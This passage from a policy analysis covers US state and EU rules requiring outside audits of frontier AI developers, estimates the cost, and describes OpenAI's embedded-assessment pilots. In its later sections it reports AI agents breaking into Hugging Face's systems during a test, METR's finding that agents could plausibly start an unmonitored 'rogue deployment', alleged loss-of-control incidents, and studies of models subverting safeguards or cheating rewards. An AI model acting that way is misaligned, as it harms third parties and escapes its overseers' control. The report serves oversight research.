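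The clause does not require the auditor to run a model. The developer must give the auditor "materials", and the Act's only example is unredacted documents. The permitted security measures, such as limits on copying and note-taking, also suit document review better than experiments. None of the audit report's seven parts is a test result. The European Code, by contrast, deals with evaluators who run tests, so it lists model access, computing budgets and engineering support.

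An auditor who could not reach a conclusion from records might argue that access to the model was "reasonably necessary". The ban on false statements gives the best grounds for this argument. If a developer has claimed that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, testing the model is the most direct check. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an auditor can usually determine whether a statement qualifies by looking at what the company knew and how it reached its claim.

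Illinois's requirements for outside model evaluation are much weaker. The framework only has to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The transparency report must give "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but a developer could report that none were involved and still comply.

The Act makes a firm promise of outside testing enforceable, but this also gives developers a reason to avoid making one. Suppose one company's framework commits it to an outside biological-risk test before each major release, while a competitor's provides for outside tests "where appropriate". If both skip the test, the auditor will have to report a deviation at the first company but may have nothing to report at the second. The first company could also face a penalty for breaking its framework. Most developers already use the vaguer wording.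 The rule on explaining material changes somewhat discourages companies from weakening a promise, since they would have to justify the change publicly.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would "effectively be requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is reasonable for terms such as "substantially complied" and "material deviations", and for frameworks full of words like "appropriate". But auditors in other fields make similar judgments, and the Illinois auditor doesn't have to make the most subjective one, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

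### When the Illinois duties begin

The Act's clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it applies when the Act as a whole takes effect, on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's client alert instead gives 1 January 2028, the date specified in the clauses on the framework and the audit. The alert dates the ban on false statements to 2027, although that clause also has no start date.

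The safer reading of Illinois law is that developers must disclose the extent of outside evaluation from January 2027, a year before they have to hire an auditor. A large developer's one argument for waiting is that its transparency report has to summarise risk assessments carried out under its framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. This would not excuse it from publishing the rest of the report, such as the model's release date and intended uses. The argument is also weak for a company that already has a framework to comply with California law.

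### Audit clauses that lawmakers dropped

California and New York both considered audit clauses for frontier developers before Illinois did. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Both laws require large developers to disclose how far they involve third parties, in terms much like those Illinois later adopted.

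An earlier version of SB 53 went further and would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Illinois enacted similar requirements a year later.

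Legislators also removed audit clauses from California bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. To explain the pattern, the committee cited a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations opposing AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. The associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit, what standards apply and how auditors are held accountable.

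This explanation is plausible, but it is the committee's inference about several bills, not a record of why SB 53 changed. The trade associations also had an interest in arguing that nobody could carry out a mandate they opposed. The Chamber also opposed SB 813, which proposed a state commission to write standards for AI audits, unless legislators amended it. It argued that seven commissioners could not master so many fields and that established standards bodies were better suited to the work.

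In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The committee said in July that the bill would have the Attorney General set professional standards for the auditors. This law fits the committee's explanation better, since legislators were apparently readier to require audits when the same bill provided for standards. A frontier developer that runs a companion chatbot may therefore need an outside auditor in California, but for child safety rather than catastrophic risk.

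New York's bill also lost an audit clause before it became law. Its legislators may have had the same worry about the lack of an auditing profession, though this is a guess based on California's experience. WTOP News reported that New York still requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law, but other accounts don't support this. Tam mentions audits only for Illinois, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 survey of such legislation, covers Illinois, California and Virginia but not New York. The report of a single audit probably stems from an earlier draft. If it were correct, New York would add one audit per developer, not one per year.

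### California certifies auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed them, according to an Axios report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026).

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over misleading reports or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO files a yearly report on its methods and on relevant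 changes in its governance and funding.

IVO status under SB 813 looks much more like a credential for model evaluators than the competence clause in Illinois does, but the definitions are hard to reconcile. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which SB 813 defines as someone who conducts covered audits. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. On that wording, a group that only tests models could not become an IVO. But another clause says an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. The agency could resolve this conflict in its criteria, and the outcome matters to nonprofits such as METR that have expertise in risk but don't check legal compliance.

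SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The law offers developers a possible benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In a summary of the two laws on Mondaq, a law firm suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the exact meaning is unclear. The clause doesn't specify which side the audit helps. A developer could cite a good audit as evidence of care, and a plaintiff could try to use one that listed problems the company never fixed.

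It is also uncertain which standards will count. In July, SB 813 provided for a commission that would publish a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither the commission nor the two standards. It directs the agency to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. Until the agency has written those criteria, a developer that commissions an audit cannot know whether it will qualify for the courtroom clause.

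AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to Mondaq's summary. To register, an auditor lists the California laws it audits under, its certifications and its services, and provides a standard procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, the fixes for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must also meet independence rules, some of which licensed accountants satisfy automatically.

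The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brings some of these deadlines forward. The agency must now publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027, instead of by 1 January 2028 as SB 813 required. The date for the AB 1405 registry is 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May for the registry, but the Order assigns the May date to the IVO requirements and the December date to a separate section of the Government Code. The Order doesn't change the 2029 ban on unregistered auditing, and nobody can sue the state for missing the new deadlines.

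Applicants will see the requirements for IVO status seven months before the auditor registry has to open, even though IVO status is supposed to build on registration as an auditor. If the agency keeps to the Order, the registry will open a month before Illinois's audit duty begins, so developers looking for an Illinois auditor in 2028 may have a list to choose from. The Order sets no date for the first IVO designation.

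The table ranks the laws by how much pressure they put on frontier developers to use outsiders.

| Law | Pressure on the developer | What the law requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538, audit clause | Duty to buy | A yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, same Act, disclosure clauses | Duty to disclose | Description of the approach to third parties, and the extent of their involvement with each model | Framework 2028, transparency reports 2027 |
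| California, SB 53 | Duty to disclose | Similar disclosures | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duty to disclose | Similar disclosures | January 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | Voluntary credential, with a possible benefit in court | Nothing from developers | IVO requirements due by 1 May 2027 |
| California, AB 1405 | None | Registration of auditors | Registry due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 2029 |

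Two other states have done less. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. Connecticut's law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### Does an Illinois audit fall under California's rules?

Several of the companies that will need an Illinois audit have their headquarters in California, and some of the auditors they hire may too. From 2029, an auditor in California must register before conducting a covered AI audit. Whether an Illinois audit is covered depends on what "state law" means in the California statute.

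On a narrow reading, the phrase means California law, which would exclude an audit of compliance with the Illinois Act. A California statute would normally use the phrase that way, and the registration form supports this reading because it includes a question about which California laws auditors audit under.

Whether an audit is a "covered AI audit" depends on the controls the auditor assesses, and the same controls may serve both Illinois and California. California's SB 53, like the Illinois Act, requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and a company will probably write one framework for both states. An auditor who checks for Illinois whether the company followed that framework is then also assessing controls that are necessary for compliance in California. When the framework is shared, the better reading seems to be that the Illinois audit is a covered AI audit, even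 if nobody commissioned it for California's purposes.

A California firm would be wise to register in any case, because registering is much cheaper than defending an unlawful audit. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a Chicago firm. Mondaq describes it as applying to persons "in California", and the firm might have to work there if the developer insists that it read documents on site.

The two sets of rules could also conflict over documents. Illinois lets the developer restrict what the auditor copies and keeps, while California makes the auditor retain supporting documentation for ten years. The parties can probably handle this by having the auditor keep its own working papers and leave the developer's files where they are, but they should write that arrangement into the contract.

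The audit that Illinois requires could also help the developer in a California lawsuit, where it might count as "relevant" if the auditor follows a standard that California has identified.

Ordinary capability tests should fall outside the registration rules because they examine a model rather than the company's controls. Safeguard testing is less clear. If a framework promises certain protections against misuse, those protections arguably count as "systems implemented for" a model and needed for compliance. On a broad reading, an evaluator who attacks them to see whether they work is carrying out a covered audit. The agency could prevent a lot of confusion by ruling out that reading.

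### Proposals that would require model testing

The Order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to change California's laws. One proposal would require all large frontier developers to host designated IVOs at their labs for periodic "audits and evaluations". Another would require independent verification of the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The state has named a group of experts to help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

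Newsom cannot impose either duty through this Order. In it, he asks about amendments to state laws, which the legislature would have to pass. If it passed them, IVOs would have guaranteed customers, and some of the required work would be model evaluation.

Massachusetts may require outside audits sooner. Axios reported in September that a bill in the state's Senate would require independent evaluation of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI supported a narrower version. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal would give Massachusetts the strictest state safeguards in the country.

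EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, a summary from before the Senate vote, describes a large economic development bill that would require safety frameworks but only set up a commission to consider third-party audits. Senators apparently added the evaluation duty later. In mid-November the bill was still with a committee of negotiators from both chambers, who have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text and get it passed, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). They could still remove the duty or cut it back to a study. If the duty survives, the law would do more for model evaluators than the Illinois Act, because it would require, three times a year, the tests they already perform.

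### Federal law

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state audit rules. The Illinois Act also provides for a milder possibility, in which a federal rule does the same job. Section 17 requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead. To qualify, a federal rule must set incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and aim to control catastrophic risk in equivalent ways. It must also require independent audits of both the developer's risk assessment and its incident reporting, on terms at least equivalent to the Act's.

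A developer declares to the agency that it intends to use this route. It then complies with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard counts as a violation in Illinois. The developer would still have to pay for an audit, but a single audit might satisfy both governments. The White House accord of September 2026 would almost certainly not qualify, because it is voluntary.

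Federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws had not produced a statute by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists these attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where they conflict with it. None of these repeals the Illinois Act, though the task force could ask a court to strike it down.

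In Congress, the leading proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also included a federal audit duty stronger than the one in Illinois. According to the California committee's analysis, a large developer would have had to engage a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check compliance and judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The Illinois auditor isn't asked to judge adequacy. Pre-emption on those terms would have given auditors more work.

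The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, one of which is third-party audits (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Illinois audit requirement would survive if "new" covers only duties that states adopt after the federal law, but it might not if "new" covers any duty that goes beyond federal law.

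Trahan has since moved towards protecting state laws, releasing an outline on 19 November under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The rewritten bill would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Its full text was not yet public at the end of November, and someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state requirement for a yearly compliance audit would presumably qualify if the federal law required no audit, but the comparison is harder if the federal audit is broader and the state one more frequent.

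The November elections shifted the politics in the states' favour by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. Opinion on pre-emption also doesn't follow party lines neatly. Keith's December article, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), describes a panel where a Republican legislator from Utah attacked the three-year clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The head of a technology trade group replied that companies need one consistent standard in all 50 states. Developers will have to start looking for auditors to comply with Illinois law in 2027, quite possibly before they know whether Congress will act.

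## How much paid work do the rules create beyond what developers buy voluntarily?

From 2028, the EU Code and the Illinois audit together will probably lead frontier developers to spend about $10 million a year on outside testing and auditing that they would not otherwise buy. That would pay for about 20 specialists. The figure could be anywhere from under $2 million to about $35 million, because fees are mostly secret and outsiders can't see how often developers claim the European exemptions.

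The rules create little additional paid work because they cover so few companies. Developers have also agreed to a lot of outside testing that no statute requires, and at least one evaluator is doing that work for free.

### Counting the companies

The Illinois Act sets thresholds for computing and revenue and does not name companies, so any count of the developers it covers involves some guesswork. Five very probably qualify: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue threshold and may have trained a large enough model, which would make seven. Three large Chinese developers would bring the total to ten, if they have crossed the computing threshold and Illinois can apply its law to them. Each covered developer needs one audit a year.

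For Europe, the count covers signatories of the safety chapter that have a systemic-risk model. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI belong in this group, Amazon and Microsoft probably do, and Mistral AI may. The Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies, some of which have not signed, so four to seven seems about right.

The number of outside evaluations per signatory depends on what it releases. The company in the earlier example had three releases in a year and needed an outside evaluator in six to eight of twelve cases, where a case is one risk in one model. The middle estimate below uses seven.

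Seven evaluations a year is close to what developers already report. The system cards mapped in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* cite a little over two outside evaluations each, so a developer with three releases a year would report six or seven. Many of those evaluations are probably much smaller than the four weeks of work the Code describes, so the Code may do more to deepen the tests developers commission than to increase their number.

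### What the work might cost

Fees are hard to find partly because contracts keep them confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's agreements with outside testers, which define "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. A tester bound by these terms can't publish its fee without permission.

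The best available substitute is the cost of employing specialists. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff. If that money was meant to last two years, each person costs about $460,000 a year, including overheads. If it was meant to last one year, all the dollar figures below double. AVERI is a nonprofit, and a commercial firm would add a profit margin.

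The estimate then needs assumptions about how long the work takes:

- For a European evaluation of one risk, the low price assumes three people for four weeks, the middle price four people for seven weeks, and the high price six people for eight weeks. The developer pays for computing separately.
- For an Illinois audit, the low price assumes three people for two months and the middle price four people for four months. The high price assumes six people for four months, the size of a team that Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI.

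The estimate also depends on how much of this work developers would have obtained anyway. Outsiders had tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for three of the Code's four specified risks, so the Code would add about a quarter of the work for that model. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only one of the four, so the Code might add three quarters. The middle estimate assumes that the Code adds half. It counts all spending on the Illinois audits as new, because developers have mostly invited outsiders to test models, not to check legal compliance.

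| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers needing an Illinois audit | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Price of an audit | $0.25 million | $0.6 million | $1 million |
| **Illinois audits, yearly total** | $1.3 million | $4.2 million | $10 million |
| EU signatories with systemic-risk models | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Outside evaluations per signatory | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Price of an evaluation | $0.1 million | $0.25 million | $0.4 million |
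| EU evaluations, yearly total | $1.2 million | $10.5 million | $33.6 million |
| Share that is new and paid for | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **New spending on EU evaluations** | $0.3 million | $5.3 million | $25.2 million |
| **New spending from both** | $1.6 million | $9.5 million | $35.2 million |

The share of new spending is the weakest assumption. If Britain's AISI and America's CAISI took on most of the extra European tests, evaluators would earn almost nothing from the Code. The share could also be higher, since some of the outside help that developers get now might not satisfy the Code. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests rather than run their own. OpenAI explains that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for such experiments. A review of methods probably isn't the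 independent model evaluation that Appendix 3.5 calls for.

The European exemptions could change the result more than the choice of salary figures. The next table again assumes that there are six signatories, that each evaluation costs $0.25 million and that half the spending is new.

| What each signatory does in a year | Evaluations, all signatories | Total value | New spending |
|---|---|---|---|
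| Three releases, no exemptions | 72 | $18 million | $9 million |
| Three releases, as in the earlier example | 42 | $10.5 million | $5.3 million |
| One release that needs full testing | 24 | $6 million | $3 million |
| The same, but it finds no evaluator for manipulation | 18 | $4.5 million | $2.3 million |

The last row probably still overstates the new spending, because manipulation tests are the most likely new purchase under the Code, and a signatory that finds no evaluator for them avoids much of the extra expense.

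Laws under discussion could add more paid work than the laws already passed. The Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluation of models every four months, or 21 evaluations a year if it covered the same seven developers. At the middle price, these would cost about $5 million a year if each evaluation covers one risk, and $21 million if each covers four. Developers could reduce the cost by using the same tests in Europe.

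### Seven customers

The six European signatories in the middle estimate are also among the seven companies that would need an Illinois audit, so an evaluator or auditor that depends on these rules has seven possible customers. If four firms shared the Illinois work equally, each would have fewer than two clients on average and earn about $1 million a year, enough to pay about two people. Losing one client would cut a firm's income from the mandate by at least half.

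The work also arrives unevenly. Developers will all need their first Illinois audit in the same year. European evaluations depend on launch dates, which developers can move at short notice, so an evaluator must either keep specialists idle or turn work down. A firm with three clients can't balance these fluctuations the way a firm with hundreds can.

The computing thresholds are fixed, so more companies may cross them as computing becomes cheaper. But the revenue test in Illinois will exclude most small developers. Evaluators that want more than a few dozen staff will need income from sources other than these two mandates.

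### What developers promised without a statute

Voluntary access to developers' internal systems had widened well before the autumn of 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March that year, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the leading companies would act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

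That exercise matters for the estimate because no law required it, and Meta took part without having signed the EU Code. If METR followed its policy of refusing money from AI companies, it also received no fee for the work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then pledged to give independent embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic hired Accenture later that month. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

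The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, alongside President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an outside "auditor or evaluator", so each can choose between a check of its conduct and a test of its models. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Five of the six companies are the developers most certain to need an Illinois audit, so the accord adds only one possible customer, Nvidia, to the low count.

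### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI turned its promises into specific agreements in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, announces pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms quoted in thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

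| Assessor | Subject | Length | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, six staff | Two reports, subject to redactions | Not reported |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, but METR refuses money from AI companies |
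| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not reported | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Not reported |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not trigger it, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's access includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and model versions saved during training, but OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones.

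The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

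OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right makes it harder for OpenAI to hide important restrictions, though readers still don't get the missing evidence.

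METR's assessment covers one training run. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens actions that earn a reward, which can also teach a model to cheat. METR may sample from saved versions of the model and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors caught. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring systems, but they have not settled its scope.

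The METR agreement is narrower than METR proposed. In October, METR published a proposal for assessing a developer's AI agents and the worst they might plausibly do. It suggested a broad survey of misalignment and, ideally, as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than the proposal.

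Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many records of earlier runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

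Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment with broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, but have not finalised it.

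Goodfire's work looks least like outside scrutiny. In its announcement, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire supplements the developer's staff. The work may make models safer, but a regulator would have little reason to treat it as independent testing.

Even these limited pilots take a lot of staff time compared with the work the legal mandates create. Apollo's pilot, with six people for four months, amounts to two person-years of specialist work, worth about $0.9 million at AVERI's costs. That is about a tenth of the new spending in the middle estimate, though Apollo may not receive this amount as income. Transluce is doing similar work without a fee and has to cover its salaries from other sources. The lack of a fee isn't always the developer's choice, since OpenAI said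 in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors and that some declined.

### "Employee-like access"

Critics objected mainly that the agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

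Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated grounds for firing the researchers involved inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Current employees may therefore be more cautious about what they tell assessors.

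OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under study.

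The critics are right about the assessors' access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's footnote confirms that METR got less than it proposed. This evidence holds even though fired employees may be biased and the parent company of Mother Jones, another critic, is suing OpenAI over copyright. It is less certain whether OpenAI has broken its promise, because the company calls these agreements a first phase.

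The missing access matters more for a compliance auditor than for METR. METR can look for cheating in a training run without reading staff messages, but an auditor who wants to know whether managers ignored a bad test result may find the answer only in those messages. thezvi notes that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Illinois audit will check this, which supports treating the audit as new spending. OpenAI's November agreements do not show that it would have bought such an audit voluntarily.

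### Why developers are buying

The laws in force explain little of the November agreements. OpenAI's pilots deal with alignment, monitoring, and models in training or internal use, which overlap with only one of the EU Code's four specified risks, loss of control. If OpenAI were mainly trying to satisfy the Code, the pilots would probably cover biological weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and finish before particular launches. The agreements also leave out the compliance audit that Illinois will require.

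Incidents fit the timing and subjects of the promises and pilots much better. The September promises came after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, and all four pilots test for the kind of failure that the attack exposed, or for weaknesses in the systems meant to catch it. But the METR exercise in February and March came before the attack, so developers also had other reasons, including reputation and the fact that outsiders sometimes find problems that a company wants to know about.

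Expected laws probably matter as well. OpenAI announced the pilots on the same day that recommendations were due in California on whether to make developers host outside auditors and evaluators. The timing may be a coincidence, but a developer that expects such a law has good reason to try out the arrangement on its own terms first, and OpenAI says it wants to help establish best practices across the industry. According to ITPro, OpenAI wrote that the agreements "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord, which suggests that the accord was one reason among several.

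California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a weaker explanation for the assessments, because it was filed too late to have started the process. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". ITPro reports that the suit was filed in the same week as OpenAI's announcement. By then OpenAI had spent weeks describing and negotiating the assessments, and Transluce had published its terms on 13 November. OpenAI may still have seen the lawsuit coming, and an outside report could help its defence.

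Several developments over the next two years would help to separate these causes:

- If signatories of the EU Code start buying tests of manipulation and non-signatories do not, the Code is the likeliest reason. No recent incident explains that particular purchase.
- If OpenAI goes ahead with Transluce's second assessment in early 2027, after public attention has moved on, that would suggest it values the work for more than publicity.
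- If Congress overrode the Illinois Act and developers still commissioned yearly compliance audits, then the mandate was adding less than the estimate assumes.
- If Meta, xAI and the other signatories of the White House Accord hired outside auditors without any incident of their own, political pressure would be the better explanation.

The effect of the rules will still be hard to isolate. A serious incident makes new laws more likely and also damages a company's reputation, so legal and reputational pressure will often rise together. With seven companies, one unusual developer can also distort any comparison. Documents might be better evidence than statistics, for example if the AI Office published how often signatories claim exemptions, or if a court case made internal emails public.

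### Who would do the audits?

The trade associations that opposed California's AB 1405 argued that AI auditing barely exists as a field. If they are right, Illinois has required companies to buy a service that no one can competently provide. The associations cited a shortage of people and a lack of standards, and the lack of standards is the more serious problem.

The number of people needed is modest. In the middle estimate, seven Illinois audits take about nine person-years of specialist work, and 42 European evaluations take about 23. Apollo alone can send six people to one developer for four months. An accounting or consulting firm could supply staff who know how to check records and internal controls, and hire technical specialists to work with them.

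However, the same few organisations also need those specialists to run outside tests before launches, staff the embedded pilots and investigate incidents. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. An Illinois audit could take METR or Apollo staff away from testing models, unless new firms train their own people.

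Hiring can't supply auditing standards, which frontier AI safety doesn't yet have. Without them, two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had "substantially complied", with no agreed way to decide which was right. OpenAI has said that embedded evaluations have no standards either, which shows that the problem extends beyond compliance audits, though the claim was also convenient for OpenAI, which was defending its own terms.

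The case for the mandate is that an auditing profession can't develop until someone creates demand for it. Few firms would train auditors for a service that no one has to buy. Illinois has given these firms about 18 months to prepare, and California's registry of auditors should open just before the duty starts. The voluntary pilots will also produce working methods, contract terms and people with experience inside a developer.

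This argument is persuasive about the first few audits, but less so about a whole profession. Few firms would build a specialist practice to compete for about $4 million a year in Illinois fees, especially while Congress may override the law. Large accounting firms could absorb the cost to enter a market they expect to grow, and nonprofits could rely on donors. For specialist start-ups, which would have neither advantage, the decisions in Massachusetts and California on whether to require model evaluations may matter more than the Illinois audit.

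## Does compliance demand favour checklist testing over open-ended investigation?

Compliance demand will probably favour checklist testing in the United States, judging by the wording of the rules. Illinois and California mostly reward work in which an evaluator or auditor reports whether each item on a preset list has been met. The EU Code requires more than a checklist from outside evaluators, but it also lets a developer use benchmark scores to help avoid hiring them. None of these rules would have created paid demand for one of the most revealing outside investigations of 2026, which examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. That investigation was open-ended, and the investigators changed their questions as they learned more.

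### Why a compliance buyer might prefer a list

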